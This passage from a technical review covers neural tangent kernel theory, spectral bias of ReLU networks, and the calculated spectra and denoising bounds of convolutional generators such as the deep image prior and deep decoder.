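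Plenk and colleagues give two remedies. The first adds a penalty (ρ/2)‖θ − θ_0‖² on the distance from the starting parameters. Continuous-time gradient descent never increases the total loss, so the penalty can never exceed the starting loss L_0, and the parameters stay within √(2L_0/ρ) of their start. That radius does not grow with the width, while the change in J per unit of distance shrinks with it. The second remedy replaces the labels by softened ones that give every class some positive probability, a common practice called label smoothing. The loss then has its minimum at finite outputs. Under either remedy, the gap between the network and its linearised model is at most of order (log k)^c/√k for all training times and all inputs in a bounded region. (With smoothing and an ordinary softmax, the statement applies to the outputs after subtracting their mean over the classes, which does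 not affect the probabilities.)

Whether the kernel stays constant can depend on whether the softmax is treated as part of the network or part of the loss. Liu, Zhu and Belkin showed that a network with a nonlinear last layer does not have a constant kernel. Plenk and colleagues count the softmax as part of the loss and linearise only the outputs before it. On a small one-dimensional problem with three classes, they found that the kernel of these outputs stayed constant while the kernel of the probabilities changed. They also trained a four-layer fully connected network to tell odd from even handwritten digits. The kernel diverged with ordinary labels. With label smoothing it settled at a value noticeably different from its initial one. With ρ = 0.01 it stayed almost constant, even at fairly low width.

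Closeness to the linearised model is less useful for the cross-entropy loss than for the squared loss. The linearised network's outputs still change through the fixed matrix JJ^T, but the gradient of the cross-entropy is not linear in those outputs. The components therefore no longer decay independently, and the formula with one rate per singular value does not hold exactly.

### Rates for networks of finite width

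Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, estimate how far a finite network's predictions are from those of an infinitely wide one, for one hidden layer and the squared loss. Over random starting weights, the infinite network's prediction at a test input follows a normal distribution at every training time. They compare this distribution with the finite network's using the quadratic Wasserstein distance, the smallest root-mean-square change that turns samples of one distribution into samples of the other. For a network of width k, the square of this distance is of order (log k)/k, so typical differences shrink roughly like 1/√k.

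Their full bound on the squared distance is

m [ a_1 log k/(λ³kd) + a_2 d (1 + t^8)/(λ^m k^(m/4)) ],

where d is the input dimension, t is the training time, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel, a_1 and a_2 are constants, and m is a number of at least 5 that has to satisfy a condition on the width. The factor t^8 comes from rare unlucky starting weights, for which the proof has only crude control. With a large m the second term is negligible as long as the training time grows no faster than a power of the width. They do not know whether t^8 is the true growth, and they have no bound that holds for all times at once. For the second term to be small, k has to exceed roughly λ^(−4), which is the eighth power of 1/σ_n. That is still steep, but far below the eighteenth power in the ReLU theorem, so much of the eighteenth power comes from the method of proof and the activation function.

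The theorem requires a bounded activation function with a bounded, smooth derivative. This includes the sigmoid but excludes ReLU, though they expect the result to hold for ReLU too. They tested the rate by training 10,000 networks on a single data point at each of several widths from 2 to 256, and the measured distance fell as a power law in the width k. Earlier work had proved that the squared distance at the start of training falls as 1/k², so it may be possible to improve the rate for trained networks. They know of no quantitative result of this kind for convolutional networks.

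### What a sufficient condition leaves open

Each of these closeness theorems implies that a wide enough network follows its linearised model, but none implies that a narrower network departs from it. A generator with 512 channels is far too narrow to meet the eighteenth-power condition, but it might still track its linearised model closely, as the exact model does at width 100 with a target of 1, or it might depart from it early. Theorists have proved a departure in only a few cases, one of which is the divergence of the kernel under cross-entropy.

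The theorems also describe a simpler procedure than most practitioners use. They cover plain gradient descent with steps of at most about 1/σ_1², or its limit of very small steps. The finite-width bounds with explicit constants are for a single hidden layer. The generator in Heckel and Soltanolkotabi's theorem has fixed filters and no channel normalisation. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi caution that if a multilayer network is not highly over-parameterised, "an associated linear model might not be a good approximation", and they study that case numerically.

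The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) still lists the passage from infinite to finite width as an open problem. Evidence about convolutional networks of ordinary width therefore has to come from calculating or measuring their Jacobians and from training them.

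## Calculated spectra of fully connected networks

The eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel determine the order in which a very wide network learns, and for simple architectures and inputs one can calculate them by hand. Most such calculations are for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. Their best-known result is spectral bias, the tendency to fit low-frequency components of the target function before high-frequency ones.

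### The kernel in closed form

Take the network with one hidden layer and fixed output weights again, now with ReLU units,

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ_j a_j max(0, w_j·x),

where each input x is a vector of length one and the hidden weights w_j start as normal random vectors. Unit j is on at x if w_j·x is positive. The gradient of f with respect to w_j is a_j x/√k if the unit is on and zero if it is off. The kernel entry for two inputs x and x' is therefore x·x' times the fraction of units that are on at both.

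In a wide network, this fraction is close to a probability. Let δ be the angle between the two inputs. In the plane that contains them, the directions of w that switch a unit on at x fill a half-circle, and the directions that switch it on at x' fill another. The half-circles overlap over an angle of π − δ, so the fraction is (π − δ)/(2π) and the kernel entry is

cos δ (π − δ)/(2π).

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, start from this kernel. Training the output weights as well adds the term (sin δ + (π − δ) cos δ)/(2π). Giving each unit a bias, a trainable constant added to its input, adds (π − δ)/(2π) if the biases start at zero. Kalvankar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, a master's thesis, studies the sum of all three:

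Θ(δ) = [sin δ + 2(π − δ) cos δ + (π − δ)] / (2π).

It falls from 1.5 for identical inputs to 0 for opposite ones.

### Why the eigenvectors are waves

When n inputs are equally spaced around a circle, the kernel entry Θ(δ) for two inputs depends only on the angle δ between them, so each row of JJ^T is the previous row shifted by one place. Multiplying a vector by this matrix is a convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around the circle, using the same weights relative to every position. Convolving a sine wave gives a sum of shifted copies of it, which is a sine wave of the same frequency, and its phase is unchanged because the weights are symmetric. The eigenvectors are therefore cos ℓθ and sin ℓθ, where the frequency ℓ is the number of full waves around the circle. The eigenvalue is about nλ_ℓ, where λ_ℓ is the average of Θ(δ) cos ℓδ over all angles δ.

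The same symmetry holds for inputs spread evenly over a sphere in any number of dimensions. The eigenvectors are then spherical harmonics, the counterpart of sine waves on a sphere, and all harmonics of the same degree ℓ share one eigenvalue.

Kalvankar works out the averages on the circle. The first two are λ_0 = 1/4 + 3/π² and λ_1 = 1/4 + 1/π². From frequency 2 upward,

λ_ℓ = (ℓ² + 3)/(π²(ℓ² − 1)²) for even ℓ, and λ_ℓ = 1/(π²ℓ²) for odd ℓ.

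Both expressions approach 1/(π²ℓ²) as ℓ grows, so the number of steps needed grows as ℓ². If the eigenvalues fell exactly as 1/ℓ², frequency 10 would need 100 times as many steps as frequency 1. The exact formulas give a larger factor:

| Frequency | Steps relative to frequency 1, if λ_ℓ = 1/ℓ² | ReLU network with biases | ReLU network without biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
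| 3 | 9 | 31 | never learned |
| 4 | 16 | 41 | 29 |
| 5 | 25 | 87 | never learned |
| 10 | 100 | 330 | 235 |

The network learns frequency 1 unusually fast because the two input coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, are themselves waves of frequency 1. The simple rule is accurate beyond the first few frequencies. For example, frequency 30 takes 99 times as many steps to learn as frequency 3.

Basri and colleagues measured how long networks take to fit pure waves of frequency ℓ on the circle to within 5%. The time grew as ℓ^1.94 both for a network with one hidden layer and biases and for one with five hidden layers, and as ℓ^2.11 for a residual network with ten. The deeper networks had only 256 units per layer, far fewer than the closeness theorems require. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) had earlier shown that a network can fit such a wave no faster than a constant times 1/ℓ. That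 bound is consistent with the 1/ℓ² rate but much looser.

### Frequencies that a network without biases misses

The last column of the table follows from writing ReLU as max(0, t) = t/2 + |t|/2. As x moves around the circle, w·x is a wave of frequency 1. Its absolute value repeats every half-turn, so it contains only even frequencies. Any sum of such units therefore has no odd frequencies above 1. Basri and colleagues prove the same for spheres of any dimension.

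Their experiments show the consequences. They fitted a network of 2,000 hidden units without biases to 51 points on the curve cos 3θ, freezing the hidden weights and optimising the output weights. The network matched every point, but only by combining even frequencies, and it strayed far from the curve between the points. When they instead trained the hidden weights by gradient descent on odd frequencies, the error did not change significantly in 1,800 steps.

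Adding biases restores the missing frequencies, which are the odd ones from 3 upward. In Kalvankar's formulas, the bias term supplies the whole eigenvalue of each of these and leaves the eigenvalues of the even frequencies from 2 upward unchanged. Earlier proofs had treated the omission of biases as harmless, but a wide network cannot learn cos 3θ without them.

### A theorem for each group of components

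These eigenvalues belong to an infinitely wide network with unlimited data. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, connect them to a finite network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by gradient descent on n examples. Choose the r leading eigenfunctions of the kernel, where λ_r is the smallest eigenvalue in the group, and let R_τ be the size of the residual along them after τ steps. With high probability,

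R_τ ≤ 2(1 − λ_r)^τ R_0 + ε,

where ε is a precision that the user chooses and R is measured per training example. Applying the theorem to larger and larger groups gives each new eigenvalue its own rate.

The theorem holds for any labels. The required width is polynomial in the number of steps, 1/λ_r and 1/ε, and does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel. A network too narrow to fit all its data can therefore still be wide enough to learn the leading components, much as in Oymak and colleagues' theory of the information space. The bound guarantees that the strong components are learned by a certain time, but it does not rule out that weak ones are learned early too.

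The theorem also requires many examples, because adjacent eigenvalues have to be distinguishable in the sampled data. For frequencies up to ℓ on the circle, n must be of order ℓ⁴/ε². Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a million points for ℓ = 10 and ε = 0.1. In their experiments, Cao and colleagues used 1,000 points and 4,096 hidden units, with inputs on a sphere in ten dimensions and a target made of harmonics of degree 1, 2 and 4. The network fitted the harmonics in order of increasing degree, even when those of higher degree had larger amplitudes.

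### Input dimension and activation function

On a sphere in D dimensions (a circle when D = 2), the eigenvalue for degree ℓ falls as ℓ^(−D) once ℓ is much larger than D. With D = 10, doubling the degree therefore multiplies the number of steps needed to learn a component by 2^10, or about 1,000. But the number of harmonics of degree ℓ also grows, as ℓ^(D−2), so the i-th largest squared singular value falls as i^(−D/(D−1)). The exponent is 2 on the circle, 1.5 on an ordinary sphere (D = 3) and 1.11 for D = 10. In high dimensions, each degree takes far longer to learn than the one below it, but the spectrum as a whole decays slowly because each degree contains many components of equal strength.

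When D is much larger than ℓ, as is more typical of real data, Cao and colleagues give a lower bound of order D^(1−ℓ) for the eigenvalues of even degree. The bound shrinks by a factor of about D with each additional degree. The number of examples also limits what a network can learn. In ten dimensions there are 935 harmonics of degree 4 or less, so 1,000 examples are barely enough to tell them apart.

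The power law comes from a kink in the ReLU kernel. Near δ = 0, Θ(δ) falls as 1.5 − |δ|/π, and a function with such a kink has Fourier coefficients that fall as 1/ℓ². *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) proves a general result for kernels that depend only on the angle between inputs. If the kernel contains a term (1 − cos δ)^ν near δ = 0, with ν not a whole number, the eigenvalues generally fall as ℓ^(−(D + 2ν − 1)). A similar term near δ = π, where inputs are opposite, has the same effect, and the two contributions can cancel for even or for odd degrees. ReLU has ν = 1/2, which gives ℓ^(−D). If the kernel is smooth everywhere, the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of ℓ.

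For some smooth activations, the eigenvalues fall exponentially or faster with frequency. If the hidden units compute sin t + cos t from their input t and only the output weights are trained, the kernel is e^(cos δ − 1), and the eigenvalue at frequency ℓ on the circle is roughly 1/(2ℓ) times the one before. Frequency 10 then needs about two billion times as many steps as frequency 1, compared with 330 times as many for the ReLU network. Kalvankar likewise expects tanh and sigmoid units to have a stronger bias toward low frequencies than ReLU. In *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I Introduction and Applications*, Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use this bias to reconstruct, from very little data, functions in theoretical physics that are known to be smooth. They found that ReLU units gave less smooth and less accurate results than tanh or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

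### What depth changes

Bietti and Bach compute the kernel of a deeper ReLU network layer by layer, each time applying the one-hidden-layer formulas to the kernel of the layer below. The corner at δ = 0 remains, with the same exponent ν = 1/2, so the eigenvalues fall as ℓ^(−D) at every depth. Bietti and Bach conclude that the kernel regime cannot account for the advantages of deep fully connected networks.

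Depth does change the constants. In their recursion, the size of the corner relative to the height of the kernel grows in proportion to the number of hidden layers, so high frequencies receive a larger share of the sum of the eigenvalues. Without biases, the missing odd frequencies have eigenvalues of zero with one hidden layer, but applying their theorem to two hidden layers gives them eigenvalues about 5/7 as large as those of neighbouring even frequencies.

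### Uneven and clustered inputs

If the density of the inputs varies, JJ^T is no longer a convolution and its eigenvectors are no longer pure waves. *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020) analyses inputs on a circle whose density is constant on each of several arcs. The time needed to learn frequency ℓ in a region is proportional to ℓ²/p, where p is the density there, because training on each of a point's close neighbours also changes the network's output at that point. In the same time, the network therefore learns frequencies twice as high in a region with four times the density. In one example with a dense and a sparse half, the network took 40 epochs (passes through the data) to fit the low frequencies in the sparse half, and by then it had fitted most of the high-frequency part in the dense half.

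Cao and colleagues tested three uneven distributions in ten dimensions, one of which put three quarters of the points on one half of the sphere. The network still fitted the lower-degree harmonics faster, although these were no longer exact eigenfunctions. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that frequency bias persists for nonuniform data and notes that most real training sets are highly clustered.

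Clustering produces spectral decay even without any effect of frequency. Oymak and colleagues consider data with K classes of C clusters each. If the inputs within a cluster were identical, J would have at most K²C nonzero singular values, one for each pair of cluster and output. For ten classes of one cluster each, the limit is 100. The corresponding patterns are constant within each cluster, as correct labels are.

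In practice, inputs in a cluster differ slightly, so the remaining singular values are small instead of zero. For example, take a cluster of two inputs separated by an angle of 0.01 radians. In Kalvankar's kernel, the pattern that moves both outputs together has eigenvalue Θ(0) + Θ(0.01), or about 3.0, and the pattern that moves them apart has eigenvalue Θ(0) − Θ(0.01), or about 0.0032. Learning different labels for the two inputs therefore takes about 930 times as many steps as learning the same label. Label errors in larger clusters are also slow to fit. If one label in a cluster of 250 is wrong, only 1/250 of the squared error lies along the pattern that the whole cluster shares, and the rest lies along the slow patterns.

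### Changing the spectrum on purpose

Coordinate networks, also called implicit neural representations, take a pixel's position as input and return its colour. The low-frequency bias that helps with noisy labels is a problem here, because the network blurs fine detail unless it trains for a very long time. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to raise the small eigenvalues.

Fourier features, which Tancik and colleagues introduced in 2020, replace each coordinate by sines and cosines of several frequencies before it enters the network. On the circle, if the network receives (cos 10θ, sin 10θ) instead of (cos θ, sin θ), its kernel becomes Θ(10δ), and frequency 10 gets the eigenvalue that frequency 1 had, so the network learns it 330 times faster. However, frequencies that are not multiples of 10 now have eigenvalue zero, so a useful encoding has to mix many frequencies. Cai, Zhu and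 colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Spectral bias Alleviation by Normalizations in Coordinate Networks*, call the result a "frequency-specified spectral bias", in which the network learns well only what matches the encoded frequencies.

Sinusoidal networks use sine as the activation and multiply the first layer's weights by a large factor, originally 30. In the example with sin t + cos t, scaling the hidden weights by 30 turns the kernel into e^(900(cos δ − 1)), which is so narrow that frequency 10 learns at about 95% of the speed of frequency 1. Without the scaling, frequency 10 learns two billion times more slowly than frequency 1.

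Combette, Venaille and Pustelnik (2025), in *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network*, found that with the original starting weights for sinusoidal networks, the mean eigenvalue grows exponentially with depth, by a factor of about 1.2 per layer. This speeds up training, but the network also produces high-frequency patterns between the training points that the target does not contain. They derived starting weights that keep the gradients stable from layer to layer, so that the mean eigenvalue should grow only linearly. In experiments, it did so with one of their two versions of the weights. With the version they recommend, it seemed to level off, which they attribute to the networks' finite depth. The eigenvectors still ran from slow to fast oscillation in the sinusoidal network they examined, so the new weights change how fast the network learns these patterns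 but not the order in which it learns them.

Normalisation layers can reduce the largest eigenvalue. The entries of a ReLU kernel are all positive, so the pattern that is constant across all inputs has a very large eigenvalue, which limits the step size for all other components. Batch normalisation removes this pattern by subtracting the mean over the training points, then divides by the standard deviation. Cai and colleagues prove that normalising the last layer preserves the order of magnitude of the mean eigenvalue while lowering the variance and the upper bound on the largest eigenvalue. On a one-dimensional signal, the largest eigenvalue dropped from about 10^6 to 10^5, and the most common value rose from about 10^−3 to about 1. Their ratio, which determines how long a typical component takes to learn, shrank from 10^9 to 10^5. However, early stopping separates signal from noise less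 well when the spectrum is flatter.

To test the theory, Kalvankar multiplied each low-frequency component of the kernel's output by the inverse of its calculated eigenvalue, which should make all of them learn at the same speed. With 4,096 random points on the circle, the ratio of the fastest to the slowest learning speed fell from about 330 to 1.4. The calculated eigenvalues therefore explain nearly all the differences in speed among these components. In a second test, he left frequencies 10 and 12 uncorrected, and they stayed close to their starting amplitudes.

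### Finite samples and finite width

Random points on a circle are not evenly spaced, so sine waves are only approximate eigenvectors. Kalvankar proves that, for a fixed set of low frequencies, the error shrinks as 1/√n. He also calculates the average strength of each frequency over random samples,

(1 − 1/n)λ_ℓ + 1.5/n,

where 1.5 is the kernel's value for identical inputs. The second term is negligible for the lowest frequencies but not for high ones. With 1,000 points it equals 0.0015, more than the eigenvalue of 0.0011 for frequency 10. Random sampling thus flattens the tail of the spectrum. In his simulations with 4,096 points, the components followed the corrected formula for the first few hundred steps and drifted away from it later, once little of them remained.

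Finite width has a similar effect as long as the kernel stays frozen. The error in the low-frequency part shrinks as one over the square root of the width, and even narrow networks have nearly correct eigenvectors for the lowest frequencies. High frequencies need more width because their eigenvalues are small and close together.

Kalvankar compared frozen kernels with kernels that changed during training, at widths from 128 to 1,024. The changing kernel reached a lower loss at 128 and 256 units, and the frozen kernel did at 1,024. During training, the changing kernel grew much stronger at frequencies 0 and 1, even when the target had its largest amplitudes at high frequencies, but its eigenvectors did not move closer to sine waves. In these narrow networks, training reinforced the initial kernel's bias toward low frequencies. This part of the thesis is purely experimental and covers one architecture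 on one kind of input.

### New inputs and realistic data

The eigenvectors of JJ^T describe only the training points. The cos 3θ example shows that a network can match a low frequency at those points and behave quite differently between them. Bowman and Montúfar (2022) proved that a sufficiently wide network with enough data is still biased towards the leading eigenfunctions of its kernel across the entire input space. Their result includes deep, convolutional and residual networks in the kernel regime, but these eigenfunctions depend on the architecture and the data and need not be low-frequency waves.

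Finding those eigenfunctions is the part of the calculations that depends most on idealised inputs. The formulas with sines and spherical harmonics require inputs of equal length, spread evenly in all directions. Kalvankar notes that for normally distributed inputs the eigenfunctions are Hermite polynomials, and the network learns those of low degree first. General distributions in many dimensions usually have no formula, so one has to compute the eigenvalues numerically from the data. A convolutional generator fitted to a single image has no distribution of inputs, so its spectrum has to be calculated from its filters.

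## Calculated spectra of convolutional generators with fixed filters

A convolutional generator is a network that outputs an image or signal by sliding small filters across its pixels. The best-known experiment fits a generator to one damaged picture, with no other training data. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) gave a convolutional network with about two million randomly initialised parameters a fixed array of random numbers as input, then ran gradient descent to bring its output close to a noisy picture. With enough steps the network reproduces the noise too, but before that it produces a picture much cleaner than its target. When the target was a JPEG-compressed image, most of the compression artefacts were missing from the output after 2,400 steps but had returned after 50,000.

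Ulyanov and colleagues tested the method, now called the deep image prior after their paper's title, on nine standard colour images with added noise. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels, where higher is better. Stopping after 1,800 steps gave 29.22 dB, and averaging the outputs of the last iterations and of two separate runs raised this to 31.00 dB. CBM3D and non-local means, two established methods that also need no training data, reached 31.42 and 30.26 dB.

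The residual formula implies that the generator would fit the clean picture first if natural images lie mostly along the patterns w_i with large singular values. *The Spectral Bias of the Deep Image Prior* (Chakrabarty and Maji, 2019) found that early stopping behaves like a low-pass filter, which keeps slow variation and removes fast variation, though researchers dispute whether that explains the whole effect. For a simple enough generator, one can calculate the patterns and their singular values exactly.

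### The deep decoder

Heckel and Hand (2018), in *Deep Decoder*, reduced the image-generating network to a few repeated operations. A deep decoder starts from a fixed array of random numbers, typically 16 by 16 pixels with k channels. Each layer replaces every channel with a weighted sum of all the channels, using the same weights at every pixel. These weights are nearly all of the trainable parameters. The layer then doubles the resolution by interpolating between neighbouring pixels, applies ReLU, and rescales each channel to a standard mean and variance. The interpolation is a convolution with a fixed triangular filter, (½, 1, ½) in one dimension, and is the only operation that lets a pixel influence its neighbours.

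Heckel and Hand deliberately used a small decoder. With 64 channels, it had 25,536 parameters for 786,432 output values, so it could fit only a small part of any noise, however long it trained. It still represented natural images about as compactly as wavelets. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi studied decoders with more parameters than pixels. These can fit any noise, so they need early stopping, as the deep image prior does.

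### The two-layer generator

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi calculate the spectrum for the smallest version that still fits simple signals faster than noise:

G(C) = ReLU(UC)v.

C is a trainable n-by-k matrix with one row per pixel and one column per channel. U is a fixed n-by-n matrix that convolves each channel with a filter u, treating the last pixel as next to the first. The fixed vector v adds up the channels, half of them with weight 1/√k and half with −1/√k. In the original decoder, C would be the random input array times a matrix of trainable weights. Training C directly leaves the set of possible outputs unchanged, although gradient descent takes a somewhat different path through it.

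Let u_i be row i of U, which is the filter shifted to pixel i, and let c_j be channel j. The output at pixel i is

G_i = (1/√k) Σ_j ± max(0, u_i·c_j).

This is the fully connected ReLU network with fixed output weights, evaluated at the input u_i. Each pixel corresponds to a data point, with a shifted filter as its input. The expected entry of JJ^T for pixels i and i' is therefore again u_i·u_i' times (π − δ)/(2π), where δ is the angle between u_i and u_i'. The factor (π − δ)/(2π) is the average fraction of channels that are on at both pixels.

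Two pixels are thus coupled only if their filters overlap. The overlap depends only on the distance between the pixels, so each row of the expected JJ^T is the previous row shifted by one place, with wrap-around. Such a matrix is circulant, and its eigenvectors are the same waves as for equally spaced inputs on a circle. They range from a constant pattern at frequency 0 to, if n is even, a pattern that alternates in sign from pixel to pixel. The choice of filter affects the singular values but not these patterns.

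Those follow from the filter alone. Let ρ_s be the inner product of the filter with a copy of itself shifted by s pixels, divided by ‖u‖². Then

σ_ℓ² = ‖u‖² Σ_s g(ρ_s) cos(2πℓs/n), with g(t) = ½ t (1 − arccos(t)/π).

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi call the resulting list of σ values the dual kernel of the filter. It describes the average of JJ^T over random initializations. The JJ^T of a single network with k channels differs from this average by an amount that shrinks as 1/√k.

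### Eight pixels

For a signal of n = 8 pixels, the triangular filter u = (1, ½, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, ½) has ‖u‖² = 1.5 and overlaps with copies of itself shifted by up to two pixels.

| Distance between pixels | Inner product of the filters | Fraction of channels on at both | Entry of JJ^T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.277 | 0.069 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |

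Each non-zero distance occurs once on either side, so

σ_ℓ² = 0.750 + 0.732 cos(πℓ/4) + 0.138 cos(πℓ/2).

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi's theorem allows step sizes up to one over the square of the filter's largest Fourier coefficient. For this filter, that coefficient is the sum of the entries, 2, so the largest allowed step size is η = 0.25. The next table gives the squared singular values and what remains unfitted after ten steps of this size. For comparison, it includes a wider triangular filter, (1, ⅔, ⅓, 0, 0, 0, ⅓, ⅔), after 17 steps at its own largest step size, 1/9.

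| Frequency | Patterns | σ², narrow filter | Unfitted after 10 steps | σ², wide filter | Unfitted after 17 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.62 | 0.6% | 3.57 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.27 | 2% | 1.85 | 2% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.61 | 19% | 0.36 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.23 | 55% | 0.15 | 76% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.16 | 67% | 0.16 | 74% |

When the signal consists only of frequencies 0 and 1, both generators have fitted at least 98% of each of its components. The narrow filter has also fitted 59% of the noise energy, and the wide one 45%. Neither could have fitted much less than 37.5%, because that share of the noise energy lies along the signal's three patterns.

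ReLU flattens the spectrum. Without it, JJ^T would be UU^T, and the squared singular values for the narrow filter would be 4, 2.91, 1, 0.09 and 0, so a linear generator with this filter could not produce the alternating pattern. With ReLU, distant pixels share fewer active channels than a pixel shares with itself, which weakens the coupling between neighbours and gives the alternating pattern a positive singular value.

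Standard interpolation uses the narrow filter (½, 1, ½). For any signal length n of at least 5, the squared singular values range from 1.62 down to 0.16. In a signal of 512 pixels, the first 50 frequencies all lie between 1.40 and 1.62, so a two-layer generator with this filter fits them at almost the same speed. Separating the lowest frequencies of a long signal requires a filter many pixels wide. A full deep decoder gets a wide filter by interpolating repeatedly. Ignoring the steps in between, five rounds of linear interpolation from 16 to 512 pixels are equivalent to a single interpolation with a triangular filter that extends 32 pixels to each side.

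### The denoising theorem

Heckel and Soltanolkotabi's main theorem applies this spectrum to a noisy signal y = x + z. The noise z is Gaussian, with variance ς²/n at every pixel, so its total energy is about ς². They assume that the clean signal x is an exact combination of the p trigonometric patterns of lowest frequency. The generator starts from small random weights and needs at least

k ≥ C_u n/ε⁸

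channels, where ε is the tolerance for departures from the linear model and C_u depends only on the filter. The user stops after

τ = log(1 − √(p/n)) / log(1 − ησ_(p+1)²)

steps. With high probability, the error is then at most

‖G(C_τ) − x‖ ≤ (1 − ησ_p²)^τ ‖x‖ + ς√(2p/n) + ε‖y‖.

The first term is signal that the generator has not fitted yet, and the last is the error from treating the network as linear. The middle term is fitted noise, which the stopping time controls. At step τ, the generator has fitted a fraction √(p/n) of the noise in the strongest pattern outside the signal, and a smaller fraction in all weaker patterns. Together these patterns add at most ς²p/n to the squared error. The p signal patterns add at most another ς²p/n, even if the generator fits their noise fully. For n = 10,000 and p = 100, the noise left in the output has at most about 14% of the length of the original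 noise vector. No method can improve on the rate √(p/n) by more than a constant factor.

The bound is useful only if the first term is also small, which requires the spectrum to drop sharply right after the p-th singular value. When p is much smaller than n, the first term is close to exp(−√(p/n) σ_p²/σ_(p+1)²) times ‖x‖. For it to fall below 1% of ‖x‖, the ratio σ_p²/σ_(p+1)² must be at least about 4.6√(n/p), or 46 in the same example. In the eight-pixel model with p = 3, the rule gives 5.7 steps for the narrow filter, which leaves 11% of frequency 1 unfitted, and 23 steps for the wide filter, which leaves 0.5%.

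Denoising is still possible when the spectrum has no sharp drop, but more noise remains. One can apply the stopping rule with a larger p than the signal requires, which also fits the noise in the extra patterns. If σ_i² = i^(−2) and the signal lies in the first 100 of 10,000 patterns, the rule requires p of about 460, which raises the noise term from 14% to 30%.

The theorem's strongest assumption is that the signal has no high-frequency components. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi justify it by noting that the power spectra of natural images fall quickly with frequency. But a sharp edge has components at every frequency, and early stopping in a linear model removes the high-frequency ones along with the noise. The theorem does not account for this loss. The assumption of white noise also matters, because noise concentrated at low frequencies would be fitted as quickly as the signal.

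The theorem requires a very large width even for eight pixels, because C_u contains the eighteenth power of β/σ_n. For the narrow filter, β is the largest Fourier coefficient, 2, and β/σ_n is 5.1, so C_u is about 5 × 10^12. With ε = 0.05, this gives a required width of roughly 10^24 channels, up to a constant factor. The wide filter, which denoises better, requires nearly 3,000 times as many.

### Incomplete measurements

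Often the problem is missing data. A magnetic resonance (MRI) scanner saves time by recording only some of an image's Fourier coefficients, and inpainting means filling in pixels that are missing altogether. In both cases the measurements are y = Ax, where A is a matrix with m rows, fewer than the n pixels. The user fits the generator by minimising ½‖A f(θ) − y‖². Alkhouri, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems*, a review of the deep image prior and its theory, give the update of the linearised network's output:

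f_(τ+1) = f_τ + ηJJ^T A^T (y − A f_τ).

If A is the identity, this is the ordinary update that gives the residual formula. In inpainting, A^T puts the mismatch at the observed pixels and zeros at the missing ones, so a missing pixel changes only through the off-diagonal entries of JJ^T that link it to observed pixels. If JJ^T were diagonal, missing pixels would keep their starting values.

If every second pixel in the eight-pixel example is deleted, the constant and alternating patterns look identical at the four remaining pixels, and so do frequencies 1 and 3. Gradient descent, run to convergence from an output of zero, splits the observed signal between the two patterns in each pair in proportion to their squared singular values. For a constant image of brightness 1, the narrow filter gives a constant part of 0.912 and an alternating part of 0.088, so the observed pixels equal 1 and the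 missing ones 0.82. For a wave of frequency 1, the missing pixels reach 69% of their true values. With the wide filter, the missing pixels reach 91% for the constant image and 85% for the wave, because its σ² for the lower-frequency pattern is a larger multiple of the other's.

The same preference for strong patterns explains why noise-free measurements may need no early stopping. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Compressive sensing with un-trained neural networks*, fitted a five-layer deep decoder to random measurements of an image, using a quarter as many measurements as pixels. The error against the true image stayed low when they trained to convergence, even though the decoder can represent any image. The error was lower for a smooth picture than for a grass texture.

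Their theorem covers a matrix A with independent normal entries of variance 1/m. For a linear generator f = Jc, gradient descent from zero ends at the shortest parameter vector ĉ that matches the measurements. If c* is any parameter vector that produces the true signal x*, then ĉ is the projection of c* onto the directions that the measurements can detect. The error is what J makes of the undetected remainder. Random measurements tend to catch the strong directions, so the remainder passes mostly through small singular values. With probability at least 1 − 3e^(−m/2),

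‖x̂ − x*‖² ≤ C ( Σ_i ⟨w_i, x*⟩²/σ_i² ) Σ_(i>2m/3) σ_i²,

where x̂ = Jĉ is the reconstruction and C is a fixed constant. The first factor is the squared length of the shortest parameter vector that produces x*, which is small for signals along strong patterns. The second is the sum of the squared singular values beyond position 2m/3. For the two-layer generator, trained to convergence, the bound gains an extra term ξ²‖x*‖² and requires k ≥ C_u m/ξ⁸ channels.

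Suppose the squared singular values decay geometrically, σ_i² = γ^i, and the signal lies in the first m/3 patterns. The bound becomes C γ^(m/3)/(1 − γ) times ‖x*‖². With γ = 0.9, the factor γ^(m/3)/(1 − γ) is 5% at 150 measurements and 0.03% at 300. The number of measurements therefore only needs to be proportional to the number of patterns in the signal.

However, geometric decay is doubtful for the two-layer generator. Heckel and Soltanolkotabi infer it from a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, but such a line indicates a power law. The dual-kernel formula also gives one. For a triangular filter many pixels wide, g(ρ_s) has the same corner at s = 0 as the ReLU kernel on the circle, so σ_ℓ² falls as 1/ℓ² at high frequencies. If σ_i² = i^(−2) and the signal lies along pattern s, the bound is about 1.5Cs²/m times ‖x*‖², so m has to grow as s² instead of s. The theorem still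 guarantees recovery of very smooth signals, but from many more measurements. Decay may be faster in deeper decoders, but the two-layer formula cannot show whether it is.

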